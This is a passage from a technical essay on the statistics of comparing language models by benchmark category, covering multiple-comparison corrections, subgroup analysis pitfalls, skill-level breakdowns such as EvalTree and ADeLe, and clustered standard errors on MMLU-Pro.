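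With 100 items and 16 disagreements, a 12 to 4 split gives A a lead of 8 points. Under the normal approximation, this lead is 2.0 standard errors and just significant, but the exact probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good models is 7.7%. A needs a split of 13 to 3, or a 10-point lead, for a significant result. The approximation is much better for larger categories. When Kotawala simulated comparisons of equally good models on 500 items, five versions of the paired test all had false positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. The simple formulas are therefore adequate for most of MMLU-Pro's subjects, but not for categories with a few dozen items.

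### Fourteen tests instead of one

A breakdown also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, because it involves more tests. If two models are equally good at everything, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so 14 independent tests have a 51% chance of at least one. The expected number of false positives is 0.05 times the number of tests, or about three for the 60 tests in the example in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026). A spectroscopist scanning for unknown lines has the same problem, because a narrower bandpass requires more separate readings to cover the same spectrum, which makes it more likely that noise will look like a line in at least one of them.

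The largest gap that chance is likely to produce is easy to calculate. For one category, the probability that the gap stays within $x$ standard errors of zero is $2\Phi(x)-1$. For $K$ independent categories, the probability that all of them do is

$$\left(2\Phi(x)-1\right)^K.$$

Setting this to one half gives the typical size of the largest gap. With 14 categories, $x$ is 1.97, or 2.7 points for subjects of 859 items. With MMLU-Pro's real subject sizes, the largest gap is about 3 points, and roughly half the time it is in philosophy, computer science or history, the three smallest subjects. With 300 independent categories of 100 items each, $x$ is 3.05 and the largest gap is about 12 points.

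*SuperGPQA* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 26,529 graduate-level questions in 285 subfields, with at least 50 questions in each and 93 on average. The paper ranked the top five models in every subfield. Two equally good models would probably score about 13 points apart in at least one subfield by chance.

Three standard corrections deal with this, and all start from p-values. A p-value is the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the observed one.

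The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%.

**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

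**Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The evaluator again sorts the p-values, then looks for the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.05/14. That result and all those before it count as findings.

Here is an invented example with 14 subjects of 859 items, in which the nine subjects not shown have p-values above 0.05:

| Position | Gap (points) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
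|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 0.0038 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.0060 | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.0120 | 0.0036 | 0.0045 | 0.0143 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.0300 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 | 0.0179 |

Without a correction, five subjects are significant. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

Holm's correction never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. The difference is usually small, but it can matter when many results are strong. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one candidate failed Bonferroni's test but passed Holm's after six others had passed. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared corrections on audits of how models treat people with particular combinations of attributes, using data with some real effects planted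 in it. Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of its findings were false. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore better suited to listing weaknesses to investigate than to publishing a claim that one model beats another at law.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power further, beyond the loss from splitting. With 14 tests, Bonferroni raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.91 standard errors. The minimum detectable gap becomes 2.91 + 0.84, or 3.76 standard errors, so in an average MMLU-Pro subject it rises from 3.8 to 5.1 points, five times the minimum for the overall score. In history it is 7.7 points. With 300 categories of 100 items each, it is 18 points.

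If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, $\sigma_D$ was about 0.46. Gemini's lead of 3.2 points in mathematics was then roughly 2.5 standard errors, and Claude's lead of 2.7 points in law was roughly 1.9. Gemini's lead would be significant if it were the only one tested, but neither reaches the threshold of 2.91 for multiple tests. A higher correlation would make both leads stronger evidence, but the correlation can't be calculated from the published accuracies alone.

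Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how the evaluator chose the category. A law firm that decided to look only at law before seeing any results has made one test, even if the table has 14 categories, while someone who reads all 14 rows and reports the most striking has made 14 tests. *evalci* applies this strictly to a ranking of nine models on MMLU, correcting for all 36 possible pairs because unreported comparisons still count. It discusses only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and three of these were not significantly different after the correction.

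### Star signs and other subgroups

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they want to know which patients a treatment helps. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes a famous cautionary example from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin for suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 not given it. The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign and combined the signs for which aspirin seemed to help least, Libra and Gemini. Among patients born under those two signs, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without. Among the rest, there were 654 deaths with aspirin and 869 without.

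This is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic. Aspirin lowered the death rate by 2.5 percentage points. With 12 equal groups, the standard error in each would have been about 1.6 points, so aspirin had a 7% chance of appearing useless or harmful in any given sign, and about a 56% chance of appearing so in at least one of the 12.

Testing whether the effect differs between subgroups is normally the right way to compare them, but here it gives the wrong answer unless the test accounts for how the signs were chosen. The investigators picked this pair of signs from 66 possible pairs because the two looked bad. A rough calculation from the death counts that ignores this choice puts the difference between the two sets of signs at 2.4 standard errors, which appears significant.

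Doctors have acted on subgroup results that seemed more plausible than one based on star signs. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* recounts a 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 patients who had had a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The 179 women in the trial seemed not to benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and didn't include women until 1998. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) reports that when a stroke trial finds no overall benefit and researchers run another trial on a subgroup that seemed to do well, the new trial very likely finds no benefit either.

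Peto gives a subgroup result somewhat more weight only if researchers had good reason to expect a difference and named the subgroup and the direction of the effect before the trial. Naming several subgroups in advance is not enough, since the results can still be seriously wrong.

### Categories found by searching the results

MMLU-Pro's subjects resemble subgroups named in advance because its builders chose them without knowing how later models would score. An evaluator comparing two new models therefore knows how many tests there are and can correct for that number. Other methods generate categories automatically, some using the models' scores.

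*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label the skill that each item requires, then groups similar skills into a tree, from broad skills down to single items. The tree doesn't depend on the results, but the method then tests many branches for low accuracy and reports the ones it finds, without correcting for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave users to allow for it when they set the accuracy threshold.

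Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*, go further and search for categories based on the inputs where a system does well or badly. They propose many candidate descriptions, calculate performance in each and sort them by it, which draws attention to the two ends of the list. Llama 3-70B and Claude 3 Opus had similar overall ratings, but they found Llama weaker at making text more professional or humorous and better at giving psychological insights. Those differences may be real, but sorting also moves the largest chance differences to the ends of the list.

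*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured how much a selected result can shrink. It tested whether 34 properties of the questions in LongBench v2, a benchmark about long documents, were related to one model's error rate. In the half of the data used for the search, 20 properties appeared to change the error rate by at least 10 percentage points. Only one of these was statistically significant before correction, with a difference of 36 points and a p-value of 0.008. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction raised the p-value to 0.28. In the other half of the data, the difference for that property was 5 points.

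Searching one part of the data and testing on the rest, as they did, is the usual safeguard. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, does the same and also corrects for the number of groups it tests. Splitting the data this way greatly reduces power. In simulations with 150 to 160 items in total, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a single real difference about 80% of the time only when it reached 36 or 37 points, and confirmed a 15-point difference less than 10% of the time.

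Overlapping categories need a different correction because Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for them. A question can be both long and about algebra, so the results for long questions and for algebra rise and fall together. Repantis and colleagues also tried a max-T test, which shuffles the errors among the items many times and records the largest difference in any category after each shuffle. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds the largest difference in all but 5% of the shuffles. When comparing two models, the equivalent is to swap their results on a random selection of items.

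If the list of categories is fixed, setting data aside has little advantage over a correction. In the earlier example of 300 categories with 100 items each, correcting for all 300 tests gives a minimum detectable gap of 18 points. If the evaluator instead searches half the items and tests the five most promising categories on the other half, each test has only 50 items, and the minimum detectable gap is 19 points even for a category that the search selects. Setting data aside becomes necessary when nobody can count the tests, for example because a person or a language model read through the errors and suggested categories that seemed to fit.

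## When a breakdown separates models that the overall score cannot

Even a very large benchmark can fail to separate some models. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) compared GPT-5 with 17 other models on its benchmark of 32,794 industrial knowledge items. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate than 14 of them and less accurate than GPT-6-sol, but its differences from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus were not significant. These three models may be about equally good at everything, or one may lead in a few areas but have those leads diluted in the average or cancelled by weaknesses elsewhere. In the second case, a test on the right category can have much more statistical power than a test on the whole benchmark, despite using fewer items.

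### A gap in one subject

Suppose that model A leads model B by $\delta$ on a fraction $f$ of the benchmark's $N$ items, and that the two are equally good on the rest. The overall gap is then only $f\delta$. Write $z$ for the size of a gap in standard errors. For the whole benchmark and for a category that contains exactly the affected items, it is

$$z_{\text{overall}} = \frac{f\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma_D}, \qquad z_{\text{category}} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{fN}}{\sigma_D} = \frac{z_{\text{overall}}}{\sqrt{f}}.$$

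Testing only the affected fraction $f$ of the items increases the gap between models by a factor of $1/f$ and the standard error by a factor of $1/\sqrt{f}$, so the ratio of the gap to its standard error increases by a factor of $1/\sqrt{f}$.

Suppose a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro is split into 14 equal subjects, with $\sigma_D = 0.4$. If A leads by 7 points in law and ties in every other subject, its overall lead is 0.5 points, or about 1.4 standard errors. The overall test has a 28% chance of detecting that lead. In law alone, the lead is about 5.1 standard errors, and the chance of detecting it is 99% even with a Bonferroni correction for testing all 14 subjects.

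Adding items is a very inefficient way to find such a gap through the overall score. The benchmark would need about 50,000 items for 80% power, about 3,600 of them in law, whereas a corrected test on law alone needs about 460.

These figures assume that the category matches the skill exactly, which real labels rarely do. Let $q$ be the share of the category's items that involve the skill, and $r$ the share of the skill's items that the category contains. The gap shrinks by the factor $q$, and the category has $r/q$ times as many items as the skill, so

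$$z_{\text{category}} = \sqrt{qr}\; z_{\text{skill}}.$$

The whole benchmark is the special case $q = f$, $r = 1$. A category twice as broad as the skill and a category that covers only half of the skill both reduce $z$ by 29%. A mismatch has a smaller effect in the earlier spectrometer example, where doubling or halving the best bandpass lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 11%.

### When the gap is in several subjects

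The overall score becomes more useful as the lead spreads. If A has the same lead in $m$ of the 14 subjects, the overall $z$ is $m/\sqrt{14}$ times the $z$ in one affected subject. The overall test needs a $z$ of 2.80 for 80% power, and a subject test with a Bonferroni correction needs 3.76. The overall test is therefore better when

$$m > \sqrt{14}\times\frac{2.80}{3.76} \approx 2.8.$$

The breakdown is better at separating the models if they differ in one or two subjects, and the overall score is better if they differ in three or more. With 57 subjects of equal size, the breakdown is better for up to about five.

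This comparison is about whether the evaluator would detect a difference in one particular affected subject. An evaluator who only wants to show that the models differ somewhere has more chances to succeed, because a difference in any affected subject is enough. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, that A needs in each affected subject for 80% power. The last column is for a joint test, which combines the evidence from all 14 subjects.

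| Subjects in which A leads | Overall score | One particular affected subject | Any affected subject | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

If detecting a difference in any one affected subject is enough, the breakdown has more power than the overall score when up to four subjects are affected. The joint test has more power than the overall score with up to five affected subjects, and about the same power with six. When A leads in every subject, the overall score is clearly the best test.

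### Gaps that cancel

Now suppose A leads by 6 points in mathematics and B leads by 6 points in law, with equal numbers of items in each and no gap elsewhere. The overall gap is zero, so adding more items won't help the overall score separate the models. Each subject's gap is 4.4 standard errors, so a corrected test has a 93% chance of detecting it.

The tie is a correct answer to the question of which model is better overall, but it is no help to a law firm.

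A joint test can detect opposite gaps without singling out a subject. For each category, the evaluator divides the observed gap $d_k$ by its standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares:

$$Q = \sum_k \left(\frac{d_k}{\text{SE}_k}\right)^2.$$

Squaring removes the signs, so opposite gaps can't cancel. If two models are equally good in all 14 subjects, $Q$ averages 14 and exceeds 23.7 only 5% of the time. With the two opposite 6-point gaps, $Q$ exceeds 23.7 more than 99% of the time.

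When the categories have equal standard errors, $Q$ splits neatly into two parts:

$$Q = \left(\frac{d}{\text{SE}}\right)^2 + \sum_k \left(\frac{d_k - d}{\text{SE}_k}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the overall gap. The first part is the square of the overall test. The rest measures how much A's lead varies between subjects, and an evaluator can test it separately, with a threshold of 22.4 for 14 subjects. In the example of a 7-point lead in law, the true gaps add 26.3 to the expected value of $Q$. Only 1.9 of that is in the overall part, so the overall score misses almost all of the evidence that the models differ.

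Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3-Opus may or may not differ in this way. If their results correlate at 0.5, Gemini's lead in mathematics and Claude's lead in law together contribute about 10 to $Q$. The other 12 subjects would have to contribute about another 14 for a significant result, and they would contribute 12 on average by chance alone.

$Q$ is most useful as a first check on whether a table of small gaps contains anything but noise. A significant $Q$ doesn't show which categories the models differ in or which model is better in each. For categories with few items, randomly swapping the two models' results, as in the max-T test, gives a more reliable threshold for $Q$.

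### Three models that tied overall

*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran et al., 2024) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which combined images with text. The models' overall accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other, but Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law. All three models are now old, but the method is still useful.

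To sort the items by skill, they had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each item and name the skill used in each step, at several levels of detail. This gave 690,000 skill tags. After merging near-identical names, they had 332 skills with at least 100 items each. Many skills occur in several benchmarks, so pooling the benchmarks produced 51% more categories of at least 100 items than treating each one separately.

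The tags seem accurate, since other models judged 94% of them relevant and people judged 96% of a smaller sample relevant. But Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the lists of skills may be incomplete. If the tags covered only half of the items that involve a skill, the category's $z$ would be about 69% of its value with perfect labels.

With this many categories, some large gaps would appear by chance. A rough check assumes, pessimistically, that every category has only 100 items and that $\sigma_D$ is 0.5 for each pair of models. Comparing one model with the average of the other two then gives a standard error of about 4.3 points. The 332 skills and three models give 996 comparisons. If these were independent, the largest chance difference would typically be about 15 points, and the Bonferroni threshold would be 17.6. Gemini's differences of 18 and 19 points both exceed this threshold.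 GPT-4o's lead of 16.7 points at identifying traffic signals would fall just short, though it would pass if $\sigma_D$ were 0.4.

Each item has about 15 skill tags, so the categories overlap heavily and the Bonferroni threshold is stricter than necessary. But the overlap also means that several similar findings may come from largely the same items. Nearly all of Gemini's greatest weaknesses were in legal skills, and together they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate tests would be.

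Correcting for chance also doesn't remove systematic errors. Moayeri and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly 50 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on several legal skills. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally good at law, this would put Claude 3 Opus roughly 30 points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yet Wang and colleagues found Claude 3 Opus slightly ahead of Gemini in law on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is the only text-only benchmark in the skill study and the source of its Claude comparison. A problem with the prompts, or with extracting the models' answers, could produce such a discrepancy, which would look highly significant in any statistical test.

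### Checking skill differences on other items

If skill differences are real, they should predict which model will do better on items that weren't used to measure them. To test this, Moayeri and colleagues took each item and calculated every model's accuracy on that item's skills, leaving out the item itself. They averaged these accuracies, giving more weight to skills with fewer items, and used the answer of the model with the highest average.

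Choosing among the three models based on their skill differences raised accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using one model for everything. The standard error on 46,000 items is about 0.2 points, so the gain is not noise. If the skill differences had been pure chance, choosing this way would have been no better than picking one of the three models at random.

On MMLU-Pro, choosing a model for each question produced a gain of between 3.5% and 6.8%, depending on the model used for comparison, so the method did more than pick the best model for each benchmark. It may not have needed hundreds of skills, though. Using MMLU-Pro's existing subjects to send mathematics questions to Gemini and law questions to Claude might achieve much of the same gain, but Moayeri and colleagues do not report that comparison.

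They also divided each skill's items into those from MMLU-Pro and those from the image benchmarks. For each of the three models, the skill accuracies on the two sets had a correlation of at least 0.79. This is good evidence that the skill labels mean something, because a skill that is hard in one kind of benchmark tends to be hard in the other. It is much weaker evidence about differences between models, because three models with identical strengths would also show a high correlation if some skills were harder than others. A better test of those differences would correlate the per-skill gaps between two models across the two sets.

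Another check has the same problem. They wrote 20 short questions for each of 60 skills and asked models each question five times. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where they were less accurate (correlation −0.675). This supports the ranking of skills by difficulty but not the gaps.

Zeng and colleagues came closer to testing gaps between models directly with EvalTree, which sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of skills. They measured how often a judge preferred Llama 3.2 3B's response to Gemma 2 2B's on 10,000 user requests, rather than each model's accuracy. They used part of the data to find branches where Llama's win rate was unusually low or high, then placed the remaining requests in the tree. Llama's win rate on those requests was generally low in the branches where it had been low before and high where it had been high. The pattern also held for requests from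 two other collections.

EvalTree is also designed to match the breadth of a category to the breadth of the weakness. It reports a branch only if accuracy is significantly low in the branch as a whole and in each of its direct sub-branches that has enough items. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic operations, the method moves down the tree instead of reporting a weakness in algebra generally. This makes sense if the sub-branches are large, but when they are small, a broad weakness may not reach significance in one of them because the test lacks power.

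A difference between models that reappears in new data may still not reflect the skill the category is named for. When Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), they found a branch about sensitive communication where two weak models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. The gap was probably real, but it reflected this preference rather than skill at communication.

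### Separating ability from difficulty

A model's accuracy in a category depends on how hard the items are as well as on the model's ability, so gaps between models are hard to compare across categories. Suppose model A's odds of answering correctly are 1.65 times model B's in every category. In a hard category, B might score 50% and A 62%. In an easy one, B might score 95% and A 97%. A's lead falls from 12 points to 2, even though its advantage in odds hasn't changed. With enough items, a statistical test would correctly detect that the leads differ, but concluding that A has a special strength in the hard category would be a mistake.

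Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to measure ability separately from difficulty. Their method, ADeLe, uses GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each item demands of 18 abilities, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. They rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To measure one of a model's abilities, they take the items that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other, and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The measured ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

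For example, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of 3,785 natural science items correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the collection had contained many more level-5 items, the model's accuracy could have dropped below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3. Differences in demand also explain why studies contradict each other about whether AI can reason, according to *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, Cambridge Judge Business School's report on the work's publication in *Nature* in April 2026.

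The ability profiles show differences between models that overall accuracy largely hides. Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.3% on the whole collection, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers) scored 69.8%. But Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improves logical and quantitative ability even in small models. The 1.5-point gap is therefore the net result of larger differences in opposite directions.

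They also tested whether the 18 demands could predict a model's success on new items. For each model, they trained a simple predictor and measured how often it gave a higher score to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the 15 models, this was 84% when the predictor was trained on other items from the same tasks, 81% when whole tasks were left out of its training and 75% when whole benchmarks were left out. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

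Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time. The improvement over that baseline is substantial but smaller than 88% might suggest.

Another advantage is that the scales don't depend on the results. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the researchers defined a moderate number of abilities in advance. Comparing two models on 18 fixed scales requires a much smaller correction than searching hundreds of skills. Each scale still needs enough items. Only about 300 items tested social understanding, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about those results. They also give less weight to levels with fewer than 100 items when they fit the curves.

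### Keeping only the most informative subjects

Sometimes the best use of a breakdown is to decide which categories to leave out of the average. Suppose that A leads B by an average of $\bar\delta$ on the items already in the average, and an evaluator considers adding a small group of items on which A leads by $\delta'$. If the variance per item is the same, the addition increases the overall $z$ only when

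$$\delta' > \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\delta.$$

Adding items with a smaller gap than this reduces the average gap more than it reduces the standard error. Choosing items by the gap between the models being compared would bias the result, so the evaluator has to choose them using other models.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to decisions about training data. To predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model, developers usually train a small model on each and compare the scores. Heineman and colleagues call the share of these comparisons that correctly predict the ranking of the large models *decision accuracy*. They measured it with models trained on 25 datasets, which gives 300 pairs.

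They define a benchmark's *signal* as the largest difference between the scores of any two models trained with similar amounts of computing power, divided by the average score. *Noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average score. This measures how much a score fluctuates as training continues, which differs from the standard error due to a limited number of items. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

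They then ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to the average one at a time, starting with the highest. The top 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than all 57, and using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6%. For AutoBencher, a benchmark of questions written by a language model, using only the top six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5%.

The improvement for MMLU is about 8 of the 300 pairs. Heineman and colleagues seem to have chosen the number of subjects after seeing the results, and they report no test on a separate set of models, so the gain could be smaller in new work.

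The definition of signal also has a weakness in small categories. If 25 equally good models answer 100 items with an average accuracy of 30% and a correlation of 0.5 between models, the best and worst will typically be about 13 points apart by chance, and that difference counts as signal. Checkpoints of a single model tend to get the same items right, so the noise measure will miss much of this error. Ranking subjects by the ratio of signal to noise can therefore favour small subjects whose items happen to suit some of the models.

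Low ratios may partly reflect bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Heineman and colleagues treat this as evidence that the ratio can identify poor-quality subjects. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7 subjects on average, and 10 or more about 8% of the time.

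Their comparisons between benchmarks are more convincing. A sample of 1,000 items from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU. AutoBencher, with about 33,000 items, was the largest benchmark they studied, but it also had the most noise between checkpoints. Its signal-to-noise ratio improved little beyond 2,000 items. For models with 13 billion parameters, the trivia benchmark TriviaQA had a signal-to-noise ratio of 60, while the average of all the knowledge benchmarks had a ratio of 10.

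To choose benchmarks for the Olmo 3 family of open language models (*Olmo 3*, 2025), the developers first grouped those that ranked 70 existing models in similar ways, then adjusted the groups by hand. They wanted each group to be about as broad as the changes they planned to make to the training data. If they were adding code, for example, they would look at the average of several coding benchmarks rather than at a single one or the average of all benchmarks.

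After calculating signal-to-noise ratios, the developers switched from samples of 1,000 items, which they had used to save computing power, to full benchmarks where these were available. They also dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no during training.

CruxEval, which asks models to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, was also too noisy to include in the average. But it measured an ability no other benchmark in the collection covered, so the developers kept it and reported its score separately.

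## Why the overall score can be less certain than it looks

On MMLU-Pro, the open-weight model calme-2.4-rys-78b scores 70.0% and Reflection-70B scores 63.4%. Exactly one of the two models is correct on 2,947 of the 12,032 items, so if the items are independent, the 6.6-point gap has a standard error of 0.45 points. The gap would then be almost 15 standard errors from zero, and 433 items would have been enough to detect it.

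But calme's lead varies a lot between subjects. For someone who wants to know which model is better across academic subjects in general, MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are a small sample, and a different 14 could have produced a much larger or smaller lead. Having over 12,000 items doesn't help much, because they all come from the same 14 subjects.

### Items that share a subject

Suppose that A's true lead in subject $k$ is $\delta + u_k$, where $\delta$ is the average over a large population of subjects and $u_k$ varies between subjects with standard deviation $\tau$. If the benchmark has $K$ subjects with $m$ items each, or $N = Km$ items in total, the standard error of the overall gap is given by

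$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the paired differences within a subject. Adding items of any kind shrinks the second term, but only adding subjects shrinks the first.

Statisticians often write this as a correction to the usual formula. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the correlation between the paired differences of two items from the same category. It equals $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma_w^2)$, and with $\sigma_D^2 = \tau^2 + \sigma_w^2$ the formula becomes

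$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{N}\times\left[1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}\right].$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Kotawala measured an ICC of 0.036 for calme and Reflection. An average subject has 859 items, so the design effect is $1 + 858 \times 0.036$, or 31.9 (31.5 with the unrounded ICC). The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which raises it from 0.45 to 2.5 points, and the 12,032 items provide about as much information as 380 independent ones.

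This correlation is small, but it makes the overall score much less certain. The difference between two models on one item is −1, 0 or 1, and for this pair it has a standard deviation of 49 points. An ICC of 0.036 therefore means that the true lead varies by about 9 points between subjects, which is small compared with 49 points but larger than calme's average lead. If the leads roughly follow a bell curve, Reflection is better in about a quarter of subjects.

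Writing more questions for the same subjects hardly makes the overall score more certain. However many correlated observations there are, they give no more information than 1/ICC independent ones, a limit that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies to repeated ratings of a single item. For calme and Reflection, the limit is equivalent to about 28 independent items per subject. Even with unlimited items in the same 14 subjects, the minimum detectable gap would be just under 7 points.

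The variation between subjects behaves like flicker noise in a spectrometer, which stays the same percentage of the signal however much light gets in.

The next table shows the effect on a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro, with 14 subjects of equal size and a standard deviation of 0.4 within each. The table's figures are in percentage points, and the quantity being estimated is the average lead across a large population of subjects.

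| Variation in the lead between subjects (τ) | Standard error of the overall gap | Minimum detectable gap | Minimum with unlimited items in the same subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The minimum detectable gap within one average subject was 3.8 points. So if a model's lead varies by 5 points between subjects, the overall score is no more precise about subjects in general than one subject's score is about that subject. Pooling all 14 subjects gives the full gain in precision only if the lead is the same in each.

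### Neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro

This correction, with the 14 subjects as clusters, is what raised Kotawala's count of unresolved neighbours in the MMLU-Pro top ten from four pairs to six. The five pairs that were resolved before the correction fared very differently:

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation between the models' results | ICC | Items needed if independent | Items needed with subject clusters |
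|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | −0.0003 | 778 | 778 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.0002 | 4,628 | 4,628 |

Distinguishing Calme from Reflection, the models ranked 4 and 5, would take 13,621 questions, 1,589 more than MMLU-Pro has. Adding those questions to the existing subjects would not be enough, because the estimate assumes that subjects stay the same size. The benchmark would need 16 subjects instead of 14.

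The correction barely affects comparisons between models that get mostly the same items right. Across the nine pairs, the ICC is at most 0.001 for the five whose results correlate at 0.75 or more, and between 0.003 and 0.036 for the other four. Two versions of one model tend to have similar strengths, so the correction matters most for comparisons between unrelated models, which are usually the ones a buyer cares about.

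Calme's lead over Reflection is still 2.6 standard errors after the correction, which is significant but just short of the 2.80 that counts as resolved. Reflection's lead over the sixth-place model, Arcee-Blitz, falls from 4.0 standard errors, which is very strong evidence of a difference, to 1.6, which is not significant. The second change is more serious, although the first looks more dramatic in the table.

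Fourteen subjects is a small sample for estimating how much a lead varies. Kotawala drew 14 subjects with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the ICCs. Six pairs were unresolved in 55% of these resamples and five in 45%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the pair Calme and Reflection, which was unresolved in only 55% of resamples. The resampling kept each pair's overall gap and correlation fixed, so the real uncertainty is larger. Leaving out one subject at a time gave five unresolved pairs when the missing subject was health, law or psychology, and six otherwise.

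With only 14 subjects, the threshold for significance should also be slightly higher than 1.96 standard errors. The usual adjustment for a small number of clusters raises it to 2.16, and calme's lead still exceeds that.

The result also depends on how the evaluator groups the items:

| Grouping | Unresolved pairs, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| 14 random groups | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
| 14 subjects | 6 |
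| 4 levels of difficulty | 9 |

The random groups are a useful check because, as expected, they have no effect. The other two alternatives are less convincing. Splitting law in half produces two groups with the same true lead, so counting them as independent understates the uncertainty about subjects in general. The four difficulty levels cover every item and aren't a sample from a larger set, so it is hard to say what correcting for them would mean. The range from five to nine therefore probably exaggerates the doubt about the subject-based result, but it does show that the correction requires a judgement about which grouping matters.

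### Clustered standard errors

The design effect formula assumes that all categories are the same size, which MMLU-Pro's subjects are not. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which don't need this assumption. For a paired comparison, with $d_{i,c}$ the difference between the two models on item $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar d$ the overall gap, the formula is equivalent to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar d)\right)^2}.$$

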